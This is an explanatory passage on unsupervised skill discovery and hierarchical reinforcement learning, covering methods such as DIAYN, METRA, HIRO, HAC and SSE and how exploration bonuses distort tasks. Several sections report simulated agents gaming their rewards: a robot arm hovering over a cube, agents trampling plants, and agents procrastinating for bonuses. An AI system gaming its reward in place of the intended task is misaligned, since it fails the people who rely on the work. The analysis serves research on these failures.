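$$r_{\text{DADS}} = \log \frac{q(s' \mid s, z)}{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} q(s' \mid s, z_i)}.$$

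Suppose there are two skills, and the model assigns the resulting state a probability of 0.9 under the active skill and 0.1 under the other. If the random labels are evenly split between the skills, the average probability is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 nats. The agent therefore has an incentive to learn skills whose results are predictable and differ from each other. A manager can also use the model to plan, since it predicts where each skill will lead.

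These differences affect which skills count as distinct. Suppose two skills move an agent around the same loop, one clockwise and one anticlockwise, both finish where they started, and the state records only position. VIC can't distinguish them because their endpoints are the same. DIAYN can't either, because both skills visit the same positions. DADS can, because the two skills lead to different next positions from any point on the loop.

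### One centimetre or ten metres

The number of labels limits all three rewards. With two equally likely skills, the agent can earn at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. Suppose both skills start in the middle of a hall and the agent's position sensor is accurate to about a millimetre. The reward is about 0.69 whether the skills end 1 cm or 10 m apart, because the discriminator can identify them almost every time in either case. An agent that has learned to lean slightly left or right would therefore gain almost no extra reward by learning to walk.

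Minor differences between skills can fully maximize mutual information, which Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe as a key limitation in *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*. Xiao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation*, give the extreme case, in which each skill visits a single state that no other skill visits. On a 20×20 grid, 16 skills that each stay in their own cell earn the maximum of log 16, or 2.77 nats, while 384 of the 400 cells remain unvisited. When Xiao, Zheng and colleagues trained DIAYN and DADS in a maze for 250,000 steps, both methods learned clearly distinguishable paths, but neither reached the right-hand side of the maze.

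Rewarding distinguishability alone gives the agent too little reason to explore, so Xiao and colleagues bring back curiosity by adding a novelty bonus within each skill. The distinguishability reward pushes the skills into separate regions, while the novelty bonus encourages each skill to expand its region until it overlaps with others. The distinguishability reward then separates them again.

### Why new states look unrewarding

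The discriminator also discourages exploration while it is still learning. Suppose an agent with 50 skills earns 3.91 nats per step in one corner of a room, where the discriminator identifies skill 7 with certainty. The agent then goes through a door into a room that no skill has visited. If the discriminator assigns equal probability to every skill there, the reward falls to 0. If it assigns a high probability to the wrong skill, the reward is negative. The new room might be an ideal place for skill 7, but the agent would earn less there until the discriminator learned to associate the room with that skill. A count bonus has the opposite effect, since it is highest on the first visit.

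DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed a solution called DISDAIN in *Learning More Skills through Optimistic Exploration* (2021). They train several discriminators and add a bonus for disagreement between them:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is one discriminator's distribution over labels and $\bar q$ is the average of all $N$. Suppose there are two skills and two discriminators. In a new room, one discriminator gives the labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other gives 0.1 and 0.9. Their average is 0.5 for each label, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, while each discriminator's own entropy is 0.33, so the bonus is 0.37. In a familiar hallway that both skills use equally, both discriminators give 0.5 and 0.5, and the bonus is 0. The ordinary reward is 0 in both places, but the bonus sends the agent to the new room, where more data could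 help.

Strouse and colleagues reported that agents learned more skills with this bonus in a grid world and on Atari games. The bonus only works if the discriminators make different predictions in unfamiliar states, which depends on how their networks generalize. The bonus also fades as the discriminators learn, and the remaining reward can still be high for skills that are 1 cm apart.

### What a perfect set of skills could solve

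Even an agent that maximized mutual information wouldn't have an optimal skill for every task. Eysenbach, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Sergey Levine proved this in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They represent each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. The achievable combinations of these shares form a shape with flat sides and corners. If a task's reward depends only on the state, at least one corner is optimal. Skills that maximize mutual information lie at corners, so each one is optimal for some task. But an agent can reach the maximum with no more distinct skills than there are states, and the shape can have many more corners than states.

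For example, suppose a world has three rooms, A, B and C, and its dynamics prevent the agent from spending more than 60% of its time in any one of them. The shape has six corners, one for each way of spending 60% of the time in one room and 40% in another. Three skills are enough to reach the maximum mutual information:

- 60% in A and 40% in B
- 60% in B and 40% in C
- 60% in C and 40% in A

If a task gives a reward of 1 per step in A, 0.5 in B and 0 in C, the first skill is optimal, with an average reward of 0.8 per step. If the rewards for B and C are swapped, the best policy spends 60% of its time in A and 40% in C, and also averages 0.8, but the best of the three skills averages only 0.7. Adding the other three corners to the set of skills would fix this, but it wouldn't increase the mutual information, so the agent has no incentive to learn them.

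The paper also shows that the average of the discovered skills is the best starting point when an adversary chooses the task and the penalty for adapting depends on how far the agent's distribution over states has to move. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so a different starting point may be better for the tasks a designer has in mind. The theorem about optimal skills assumes that the agent uses one skill for the whole task, but a manager that switches skills partway through can produce behaviour that no single skill does.

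### Rewarding distance

A different response to the 1 cm problem is to measure how far apart the skills take the agent. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, set out how this changes the objective. Mutual information compares the joint distribution $p(s,z)$ with $p(s)p(z)$, which is what the distribution would be if states and labels were unrelated. It makes this comparison with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on how well one can tell the two distributions apart, but not on the distance between states. Distance-based methods use the Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It has an equivalent form:

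$$I_W(S;Z) = \max_{f}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\left[f(s,z)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(s,\tilde z)\right]\Big).$$

The function $f$ scores how well a state matches a label. In the first average, $z$ is the label the agent was using when it reached $s$, and in the second, $\tilde z$ is drawn independently of $s$. The difference between two scores can't exceed the distance between their inputs, so a large difference requires inputs that are far apart.

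To get a reward from this, researchers treat each label as a vector, set $f(s,z) = \phi(s)^\top z$, where $\phi$ is a learned map from states to vectors, and consider only the final state. If the labels average to zero, the second expectation is zero. Subtracting the starting state's score doesn't change the objective, because the agent draws the label independently of where it starts. The remaining quantity, $(\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0))^\top z$, is a sum of one-step changes, so each step can have its own reward:

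$$r_{\text{int}} = \left(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\right)^\top z.$$

If $z$ is (1, 0) and a step changes $\phi$ by (0.6, 0.3), the agent receives a reward of 0.6, and reversing the step would give it a reward of −0.6.

Seohong Park and colleagues introduced the first widely used version, Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), in 2022. It limits the change in $\phi$ to at most the straight-line distance between the two states. Suppose the two skills in the hall have labels +1 and −1 and lead in opposite directions from the centre. With distance in metres, skills that end 1 cm apart can each earn at most 0.005 in total, while skills that end 10 m apart can each earn up to 5, so the agent now has a strong incentive to learn to walk.

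But LSD assumes that straight-line distance between states is meaningful. If the state lists positions in metres and joint angles in degrees, waving an arm through 90 degrees counts as much as walking 90 metres. For camera images, the distance depends on how many pixels change. METRA, which Seohong Park, Oleh Rybkin and Levine introduced in 2023, uses time instead. It requires that

$$\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s)\rVert \le 1$$

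for any two states one step apart, so the distance between two states in the learned space can't be more than the number of steps between them. This doesn't require coordinates, and it works with images. It does assume that states that take longer to reach are more worth reaching.

This solves the problem of the picture panel from the discussion of empowerment. If the agent can switch from any of 1,000 pictures to any other in one step, all the pictures are within a distance of 1 of each other, so the panel can add at most 1 to the reward for a whole episode. But suppose the panel instead has a dial that the agent can turn one click per step, up to 500 clicks either way. Even if the dial controls nothing of interest, turning it to one end earns up to 500, as much as walking 500 steps in one direction, because it takes just as many steps.

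Behaviour that ends where it began also gets no total reward. Rho and colleagues point out that if a robot's state is measured relative to its own body, it returns to almost the same state after each walking cycle, so the rewards over the cycle cancel out. They report that adding global coordinates or a clock to the state doesn't solve this in practice, because the added variables dominate the learned space.

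### Do the skills help with later tasks?

The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark, which Michael Laskin and colleagues released in 2021, was an early attempt to compare these methods fairly. Agents first trained without an extrinsic reward in one of three simulated bodies (a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot or a robot arm), then had 100,000 steps to adapt to each of 12 tasks. Skill-discovery methods such as DIAYN generally did worse than methods that rewarded curiosity or broad coverage of states, and no method came close to solving the whole benchmark.

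The METRA paper reported that its method learned varied ways of moving for a simulated quadruped and humanoid directly from camera images, which earlier methods had failed to do. A manager trained to choose among finished skills did better on most tasks with METRA's skills than with those from earlier methods. Many of those tasks involved reaching distant goals, which suits METRA's reward for travelling far.

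In *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL*, Park, Oh and colleagues (2026) later found that METRA's skills depended heavily on where the agent started. During skill training, every episode began at the same point, and the policy could see its absolute position. When the researchers moved the starting point, the same skill label produced a different path. They built GenDa on top of METRA and tested both methods by giving a manager a fixed set of skills and a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

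| Task | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, fixed start | 52% | 83% |
| Humanoid, random start | 4% | 68% |
| Humanoid, hard maze | 0% | 41% |
| Quadruped, fixed start | 81% | 78% |
| Quadruped, random start | 4% | 35% |

*Success rates, averaged over four runs.*

GenDa changes METRA in two ways. First, it replaces each stored episode's label with the direction in which the episode moves under the current $\phi$. METRA reuses episodes with the label the agent drew at the time, but the meaning of a label changes as $\phi$ changes, so an episode recorded as "label 3" may now look much more like label 8. Relabelling alone could let $\phi$ collapse so that all episodes point the same way, so Park and colleagues added a term that spreads the directions out. Second, GenDa removes most of the information that $\phi$ already captures, such as global position, from the policy's input, but keeps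 things like joint angles.

Without this second change, the quadruped still reached a wide range of places during skill training, but struggled with random starts afterwards. Coverage during training is therefore weak evidence that a manager can reuse the skills. The savings in data varied by task. With 2 million training steps instead of 10 million, GenDa's humanoid still succeeded 77% of the time from random starts, but its success rate in the hard maze fell from 41% to 14%. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a reward for covering distance discourages the small, precise movements needed to handle objects.

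Chang and colleagues used symmetry to reuse skills. A robot that can walk north shouldn't have to learn separately to walk east. They proved that if an environment looks the same after a rotation, the Wasserstein objective has an optimal solution in which rotating the state and the label rotates the action. They built this symmetry into $\phi$ and report wider coverage and faster learning on later tasks than with a strong distance-based method.

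### Skills with fewer side effects

Most of these rewards treat the state as a single whole, so a skill that picks up a wrench and knocks over a cup is as distinguishable as one that only picks up the wrench. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead assign each skill a target variable, such as the wrench. They compute the diversity reward from that variable alone, then subtract a penalty for any change in the others:

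$$r_{\text{focused}} = \sum_{i \in V_z} r_i - \ell(s_0, s_T),$$

where $V_z$ is the set of target variables for skill $z$, $r_i$ is the VIC, DIAYN or LSD reward computed on variable $i$, and $\ell$ is the penalty.

They compared this with DUSDi, a 2024 method that also assigns variables to skills but reduces side effects by minimizing mutual information between the label and the other variables. This doesn't penalize side effects that all skills share. If every skill knocks over the cup, the cup's state doesn't depend on the label, so the mutual information between them is zero.

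The tests used three grid worlds with 16 skills each. In a four-room world with a tool in each room, Colaço Carr and colleagues counted how many states the agent could reach by chaining skills. By their summary measure, focusing improved coverage by a factor of 5.3 for VIC, 2.7 for DIAYN and 3.0 for LSD. DUSDi did about as well in this test, which suggests that the gain came from assigning skills to the tools rather than from the penalty.

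The penalty mattered more in the other two worlds. In one, the agent had to gather resources without trampling plants. In the other, it had to collect treasure from a mud patch and leave fewer than five muddy cells behind. Only agents with focused skills solved the mud task, and they failed when the researchers set the penalty to zero. In a further test, the manager's reward did not depend on trampled plants or muddy cells. Agents with focused skills still avoided the damage, while the others earned the reward but failed at the intended task.

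This result on reward hacking is encouraging, but the worlds were tiny, and the researchers supplied the list of variables and chose which ones to train skills for. None of the skills in the plant world targeted the plants, so an agent whose task was to clear them would have had no skill trained for it.

### Guidance from recorded movement

Rewarding diversity also works poorly when a body can move in many useless ways. Rho and colleagues trained DIAYN and METRA on a simulated humanoid whose policy outputs 69 numbers at each timestep, and neither method learned meaningful behaviour. With METRA, the arms, legs, torso and head moved independently and arbitrarily. Such movements can vary a lot without the humanoid ever taking a usable step.

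Reference-Grounded Skill Discovery starts with 20 recordings of human movement, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching. A network learns to assign every moment in a recording the same direction in the space of labels, and to assign different recordings different directions. The agent then trains on DIAYN's reward, which encourages it to imitate a recording when its label matches that recording, and to make a new but related movement when its label lies between recordings. From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the agent learned to sidestep while turning by various amounts.

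In a later test, a manager had to reach goals while moving in a given style. Only the agent with these skills kept to the style consistently. When told to walk backward to a goal in front of it, this agent took a long detour to arrive backward. An agent trained with CALM, an imitation method, eventually ignored the style and ran forward. Another imitation method, Meta-Motivo, generally produced more natural copies of the original recordings, so the new method's advantage was in varying them.

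The recordings show which differences in behaviour matter to people, which mutual information can't measure. The variables in Focused Skill Discovery serve the same purpose in grid worlds. In both cases, the agent discovers skills within limits that a person has set.

### A comparison with fruit flies

In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) asked which intrinsic reward produces behaviour most like an animal's. They used 20 intrinsic rewards, and no task, to train agents in a simulated fruit fly body. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent chose one of seven ready-made movements: forward, stop, groom, and two strengths of turn in each direction. Each agent made 50 million decisions in arenas with obstacles and smells. The researchers then held the simulated fly in place on a rotating ball, in darkness, to match an earlier experiment on nine real flies. Each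 agent did nine 30-minute runs.

The earlier experiment had found that activity in one region of a fly's brain weakly predicts, 8 to 15 seconds in advance, whether the fly's next turn will be left or right. Kutscher and colleagues tested whether the agents' internal activity did the same. They scored predictions by averaging the accuracy on left turns and the accuracy on right turns, so guessing scores 50%.

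| | From internal activity | From earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

*Accuracy in predicting the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead.*

DIAYN's scores were higher than the flies', but the ratio between its two scores was the same, about 1.1. The balance of left and right turns also varied about as much across its skills as it does across individual flies. Nine of the 20 agents never turned or turned in only one direction. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may favour a population of flies with different habits, which together cover more ground.

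The evidence for DIAYN is weaker than these figures suggest. The researchers trained each agent only once, so the ranking might change if they were trained again. DIAYN also kept one label for each 30-minute run, and a skill that always favours left turns makes its future turns easy to predict. VIC changed labels every 5 seconds and DADS every 10, so VIC always switched labels between the period used for the prediction and the turn, and DADS usually did. Readings from DIAYN's simulated body alone predicted turns with 79.1% accuracy, so there may be little planning behind the 82.1%.

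Holding a label for a long time wasn't enough, though. An untrained version of DIAYN's network with the same schedule scored only 54%, and CSF, another skill-discovery method, scored 53% even though it kept its labels for the full 30 minutes.

The data from real flies has a similar complication. One fly made 140 left turns and 2 right turns, while another made 27 left and 543 right. The published counts imply that knowing only which fly was turning would be enough to score about 63%. The earlier experimenters attributed part of this bias to small asymmetries in how they had mounted the flies on the ball. The study therefore supports the idea that DIAYN's skills resemble the persistent habits of individual flies, but it didn't test whether those skills are useful to an agent or a fly.

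## How the two levels of a hierarchy fail each other

Most of the skill-discovery methods finish training their skills before a manager uses them. Many hierarchical agents instead train both levels at once, the manager on the task reward and the worker on a reward for reaching subgoals. Each level is then part of the other's environment, which causes problems that neither would have alone.

### The same subgoal, a different outcome

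The manager's actions are subgoals, and the worker's behaviour determines where each one leads. While the worker is still learning, the same subgoal leads to different states at different times. This non-stationarity is a problem because Q-learning and similar methods assume that the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, stays fixed.

Suppose the manager tells a four-legged robot to move 5 metres east. The worker succeeds in 10% of its first 1,000 attempts and 90% of its next 1,000. A manager that learns from all 2,000 stored attempts will estimate a success rate of 50%, although the current rate is 90%. It could learn only from recent attempts, as "on-policy" methods do, but it would then need far more data. Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, point out that the worker's exploration adds to the problem, because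 random variation in its actions also affects where the robot ends up when given a subgoal.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, kept the old experience and corrected it. Every $c$ steps, the manager of their agent, HIRO, sets a subgoal $g$, which is a desired change in the robot's position and joint angles. If the worker moves from state $s$ to $s'$, its reward is

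$$r_{\text{int}} = -\lVert s + g - s' \rVert.$$

The agent then subtracts the movement from $g$, so the target stays in the same place. If the subgoal is 5 metres away and the robot moves 2 metres towards it, the reward is −3 and the new subgoal is 3 metres away.

HIRO corrects a stored decision in four steps:

1. It retrieves the subgoal, the states the worker passed through, the worker's actions and the task reward.
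2. It lists ten candidate subgoals: the original, the change that actually happened, and eight random variations on that change.
3. For each candidate, it calculates which actions the current worker would take in the stored states, and adds up the squared differences from the stored actions.
4. It replaces the original subgoal with the candidate that has the smallest total, and trains the manager on the edited record.

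Suppose the manager set a subgoal of 5 metres, but the untrained worker took three weak actions of strength 0.2 and moved the robot only 1 metre. Given a 5-metre subgoal, the current worker would use a strength of 0.9 each time, so the squared differences from the stored actions would total 3 × 0.7² = 1.47. Given a 1-metre subgoal, it would use 0.25, for a total of 0.0075. HIRO therefore changes the stored subgoal to 1 metre, because that subgoal would now produce roughly the same behaviour. The correction is approximate, since there may be no close match to the stored actions among the ten candidate subgoals.

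Nachum and colleagues tested HIRO on a simulated ant robot. In Ant Maze, the robot had to get through a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, it had to push a block out of its way, and pushing in the obvious direction would block the route. In Ant Fall, it had to push a block into a chasm and walk across the block. HIRO's best policies from 10 million training steps, averaged over ten runs, succeeded 99% of the time in Ant Maze, 92% in Ant Push and 66% in Ant Fall. A flat agent made almost no progress. Their version of FeUdal Networks scored 0 on all three tasks, but they had no official code and left out its recurrent network.

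HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks without the correction, but the correction helped significantly on Ant Push and Ant Fall. Nachum and colleagues also tried a simpler solution, training the worker for 2 million steps and then freezing it. Freezing the worker did better than the correction on Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples and avoids bombs, and needs much the same movements throughout. It did worse on the harder navigation tasks, where different stages require different movements that a frozen worker can't learn.

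Levy and colleagues independently developed another solution, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), which trains the manager as if the worker were already perfect. Suppose the manager chooses subgoal A and the worker has 5 steps to reach it but ends up at B. HAC then changes the manager's choice in the record from A to B. A perfect worker given subgoal B would also have ended up there, so the record stays valid as the real worker changes. The manager's reward is 0 if the agent has reached the final goal and −1 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on the worker's route.

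This alone doesn't help if the agent never reaches the final goal, because every decision earns −1. HAC therefore also copies the records and, in the copies, replaces the final goal with a place the agent reached. If the run ended at E, the copy treats E as the goal, and the last decision earns 0. HAC does the same with the worker's records. This second technique comes from Hindsight Experience Replay, which Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017.

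In every task Levy and colleagues tried, including grid worlds and simulated robots, three-level agents outperformed two-level agents, and both outperformed a flat agent that also used hindsight goals. Two-level HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on three robot tasks. But HIRO didn't use hindsight goals, so the comparison doesn't show which method deals better with a changing worker. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two methods' relabelling techniques more directly in a U-shaped ant maze. Both techniques sped up learning, and HIRO's did better than HAC's. This result comes from only one maze, but it suggests that HAC's earlier advantage may have come from the hindsight goals.

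### Subgoals the worker can't reach

HAC's relabelling can hide the manager's mistakes. Suppose the manager chooses a point behind a wall, and the worker walks up to the wall and stops. The edited record shows that the manager chose the foot of the wall and the agent got there, so it contains no evidence that the point behind the wall was a bad choice. If the worker has 5 steps per subgoal, the manager never learns about any subgoal that takes more than 5 steps to reach. Its value network may give some of these subgoals a high value by accident, and the manager will then keep choosing them.

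Levy and colleagues considered this the most serious flaw in using hindsight alone, and added "subgoal testing" to fix it. On a random fraction of decisions, the worker must follow its current policy without exploratory noise. If it misses the subgoal, the manager's original choice receives a penalty equal to the number of steps allowed, here −5. An impossible subgoal receives only penalties, so its estimated value falls to −5. The value of a subgoal that the worker could reach but hasn't yet mastered falls much less. If its hindsight records give it a value of −3 and a tenth of its records are penalties, its estimate is 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × (−5) = −3.2. HAC did worse without the tests, and also when it penalized every miss, including those that might be due to the worker's exploratory noise.

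*Strict Subgoal Execution* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removed hindsight from the manager's training. Its agent, SSE, places a grid of landmarks over the maze. The manager can choose any point as a subgoal, and a shortest-path algorithm plans a series of waypoints for the worker. Suppose the route to D goes through A, B and C, and the worker gets stuck after B. The episode ends immediately, and SSE stores two records. The first lists D as the manager's subgoal, with no reward and the episode marked as ended. The second lists B as the subgoal, with whatever task reward the agent had collected by then. The manager therefore gets credit for the part of the route that the worker completed, but not for choosing D.

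Because the manager loses all later reward when a subgoal fails, it learns to avoid difficult places, including ones it may need to explore. Hwang and colleagues compensate with a separate exploration policy, which chooses the final goal, the subgoal with the highest estimated value or a rarely visited area, each a third of the time. SSE also steers its routes away from places where the worker often fails by increasing the weight of path segments that end there. In most tasks, if the failure rate at a segment's end is above 20%, SSE multiplies the segment's weight by 5 times that rate, so a failure rate of 40% doubles the weight.

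The researchers tested SSE on nine tasks with sparse rewards, against seven other methods, including HIRO. Averaged over five runs, SSE generally learned faster or succeeded more often, and the difference was largest in tasks with several stages. In the hardest one, an ant had to collect two keys in order and then reach a goal, within 3,000 steps. After about 3 million training steps, SSE completed the task with three manager decisions, while the other methods largely failed. SSE also failed to learn this task when its manager used hindsight relabelling or an ordinary replay buffer. This is good evidence that the way the manager learns from failed subgoals mattered, because the rest of the agent stayed the same.

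SSE's advantage was smaller on simpler tasks. In a maze with a narrow gap, SSE needed 432 episodes to reach 60% success, while BEAG, a graph-based method with no manager, needed 425. When the ant had to fetch one key first, SSE needed 1,658 episodes, and BEAG never reached 60%.

SSE depends on several favourable conditions. It is given the range of possible goals in advance, and its observations include which keys the agent holds. The comparison also puts HIRO at a disadvantage, because HIRO's original navigation tasks rewarded the ant for approaching the target, while SSE's rewarded it only on arrival. SSE's manager uses a discount factor of 0.4, which favours solutions with very few decisions. A reward that arrives with the tenth decision is worth only about 0.03% of its full value at the first. Because every missed subgoal ends the episode, the manager gets no practice at recovering from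 one. On a physical robot, someone would also have to reset the robot after each miss.

*S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) instead encourages the manager to choose subgoals with predictable outcomes. The method, Stable Subgoal Selection, trains a network to predict the range of places where the worker might be 10 steps later, then reduces the manager's reward according to the variance of that prediction. It does this with a potential-based formula, a kind of added reward designed to leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose that when the subgoal is in a doorway, the robot ends up 2 metres left of the subgoal half the time and 2 metres right of it the other half, giving a variance of 4. If a subgoal at a nearby junction leads to misses of half a metre either way, the variance is 0.25, so the manager has an incentive to choose the junction.

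But the variance is zero if the worker walks into the same wall every time or if the manager tells it to stay where it is, so low variance doesn't mean success. Srivastava and Jerath report that, in Ant Push, the worker's end points moved closer to its subgoals during training and did not collapse around its starting position. This suggests that the manager didn't simply learn to set trivial subgoals, at least in that task.

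They added S3 to HRAC, a method that restricts the manager to subgoals within a fixed number of steps. The results below are averages over five runs of 5 million steps, with standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HRAC | HIRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 0.0% ± 0.0 | 5.9% ± 5.9 |
| Ant Push | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 18.0% ± 18.0 | 13.4% ± 10.1 |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 83.2% ± 3.9 | 79.0% ± 6.7 |

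Only the improvement on Ant Fall is clear. Predictability plausibly matters most there, because a small error in pushing the block can make the task impossible. HIRO's scores on Ant Fall and Ant Push are far below the 66% and 92% that Nachum and colleagues reported. They trained for twice as long and reported the best policy from each run, but they also said that HIRO performed well after a few million steps, so training time probably doesn't explain the whole gap. S3 is also a workshop paper, so its ranking of the three methods is tentative.

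### Skills that collapse

HIRO's manager sets a new subgoal at fixed intervals. The option-critic architecture, which Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup published in 2017, instead learns when to switch options. It trains the options' policies, their termination conditions and the manager together on the task reward. The designer doesn't have to define any subgoals, but the options often collapse, leaving the agent with effectively no hierarchy. According to Nachum and colleagues, the agent may learn an option that ends after every step, or a single option that runs for the whole episode.

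*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that an optimal policy doesn't need options, because primitive actions are enough. Suppose an agent must take six steps down a corridor to earn a reward of 1. It can run a "walk right" option for all six steps, choose that option again at every step, or use one large option that covers the corridor and everything else in the building. All three earn the same return, so the task reward gives the agent no reason to prefer skills of a useful length.

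Errors in the value estimates can make an agent switch options needlessly. Suppose eight options are equally good in every state, but each estimate contains an independent random error at every step. The current option will have the highest estimate on only one step in eight, on average, so an agent that always picks the option with the highest estimate will switch on the other seven, even though it gains nothing by switching.

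In *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017), Harb and colleagues modified option-critic by adding a "deliberation cost", a small penalty η for ending an option. The agent then switches only if another option is worth at least η more than the current one, as *Enhancing Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning through Change Point Detection in Time Series* (2025) explains. If the current option is worth 0.80 and the best alternative 0.82, the agent would switch without the penalty but continues when η = 0.05. It would still switch to an option worth 0.90. Harb and colleagues found that the penalty kept options from getting shorter. In one environment, the agent mostly ended options at intersections, where it had a real decision to make.

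The drawback is that the agent may ignore useful switches. If the switching penalty η is 0.05 and stepping aside for an obstacle would gain 0.03, the agent keeps going. The penalty also doesn't prevent one option from doing everything, and can even encourage it, because an agent that never switches is never penalised. Ignoring discounting, an agent that switches ten times loses 0.5, so specialised skills have to improve the return by more than 0.5 to beat a single general one. A later variant, Interest Option-Critic, addresses this form of collapse by learning which states each option should be available in.

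*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (2026) describes an earlier method that replaces the fixed penalty with one that shrinks the longer an option has been running. It argues that basing the penalty on duration can keep the agent in an option when it should switch, and proposes a cost based on the difference in value between the current option and the best alternative.

Subgoal rewards make collapse less likely, because reaching different places requires different behaviour. They can also teach the worker basic movements before the agent has solved the task. Nachum and colleagues tried several versions of option-critic on their ant tasks, and none performed reasonably. They thought this was mainly because the options learned only from the task reward, which made walking hard to learn.

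### Subgoal rewards the worker can exploit

A worker can also increase its subgoal reward without making the change the manager needs. HIRO's reward combines the position of the ant's torso and the angles of its joints into one distance. Suppose a subgoal is 1 metre ahead and requires four joints to turn by 1 radian each. The initial distance is √(1² + 4 × 1²), or about 2.24. If the ant turns its joints to the required angles without taking a step, the distance falls to 1, even though its torso is still 1 metre from the subgoal.

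This didn't stop HIRO from learning to walk, since the ant could still increase its reward by covering the remaining metre. A designer who knows that the joints don't matter can leave them out of the subgoal. Another solution is to reward the worker only for arriving, as HAC and SSE do. But this makes the worker's reward sparse again, and the designer has to decide how close counts as arriving. Hwang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for the ant. When they reduced it to 0.1, performance fell on long tasks because the worker had to be too precise.

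These exploits are harder to avoid when a robot has to handle objects. Three Stanford students found several of them in a 2026 course project, when they applied HIRO to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube and move it to a target. This is coursework on a single task, so it is more useful as an illustration than as evidence about hierarchical agents in general. The subgoals specified positions for the gripper and the cube, and each change to the worker's reward led to a new problem:

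- The original reward penalized the worker for the cube's distance from its subgoal before the arm could even touch the cube, and the agent failed to learn the task.
- The students then counted the cube's distance only while the arm was holding it. The worker learned to approach the cube but never close the gripper, because grasping the cube would have triggered the penalty.
- When they added a reward for getting close to the cube, the arm hovered just above it.
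- When they added a reward for lifting the cube, the arm raised it slightly and stopped.

A flat agent solved the task almost perfectly within about 200,000 steps. The best hierarchical version reached the same success rate, but it took about 500,000 steps and earned less reward. This version used subgoals based on the distances between the gripper, the cube and the target, along with further changes to the reward.

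The students also tested whether the manager contributed anything. In one run, the worker received part of the task reward throughout training, and the agent solved the task. In another, they gradually removed that reward, and the success rate stayed near zero. They concluded that the worker was learning the task mostly by itself. This fits Hafner and colleagues' objection to FeUdal Networks, that a worker with access to the task reward may not need its manager. But the students acknowledged that the task was short and its reward was dense, so a manager had little to add.

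## What happens to the task when an intrinsic reward is added

The students' robot arm hovered over the cube because hovering earned more reward than grasping it. A flat agent with a single exploration bonus can also learn to collect the bonus instead of completing the task, even when the bonus is very small.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent can reach a goal in 10 steps. The goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, so at the start it is worth 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904. Next to the agent is a spot where it earns an intrinsic reward of 0.05 at every step, starting now, and this reward never runs out. Staying there is worth

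$$0.05\,(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.05}{1 - 0.99} = 5.$$

The best policy for the combined reward is therefore to stay put forever, even though each bonus is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal. Staying put and going to the goal are equally good when the bonus is 0.904 × 0.01, or about 0.009 per step. If the agent can also collect the bonus on its way to the goal, this threshold rises only to 0.01.

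A bonus that fades is less dangerous, but it can still delay the agent. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, call this "procrastinating". Their agent received a bonus of β divided by the number of times it had visited its current state in the episode. When the agent is next to a goal worth 1, waiting one step reduces the return from the goal by 1 − γ. With β = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, that loss is 0.005, but the second, third and fourth visits to the same state give bonuses of 0.0125, 0.0083 and 0.0063, so the best policy waits three steps before finishing. With β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting loses 0.01 and gains at most 0.0025, so the agent should finish immediately.

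The obvious solution is to reduce β until the problem disappears. But the safe value depends on the discount factor and on how far away the goal is:

| Steps to the goal | Break-even bonus, γ = 0.99 | Break-even bonus, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0090 | 0.00099 |
| 100 | 0.0037 | 0.00090 |
| 300 | 0.0005 | 0.00074 |

An agent needs a bonus most when the goal is far away, but that is also when even a small bonus can outweigh the goal's reward. The designer usually doesn't know the distance in advance, and a bonus small enough to be safe for a goal 300 steps away may be too weak to help the agent find it. When Villalobos-Arias and colleagues tuned β by hand for a count bonus, they chose 1 for an 8×8 DoorKey puzzle and 0.01 for the 16×16 version. For ICM, their choices on five maps ranged from 0.1 to 0.000001.

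The best weight for the intrinsic reward can also change during training. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong et al., 2022) reports that keeping the weight fixed gave worse results in its experiments.

### Three errors that look alike

When an agent earns a lot of reward without doing its job, there are three different things that could be wrong with the reward.

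The task reward itself may be wrong. In Colaço Carr and colleagues' plant world, the manager's reward did not depend on whether agents trampled plants, so most agents earned it and trampled them. Removing every intrinsic reward would not have fixed this.

Even when the task reward is correct, a bonus can outweigh it, as in the calculation above. Removing the bonus restores the correct objective, but the agent may then never find the goal.

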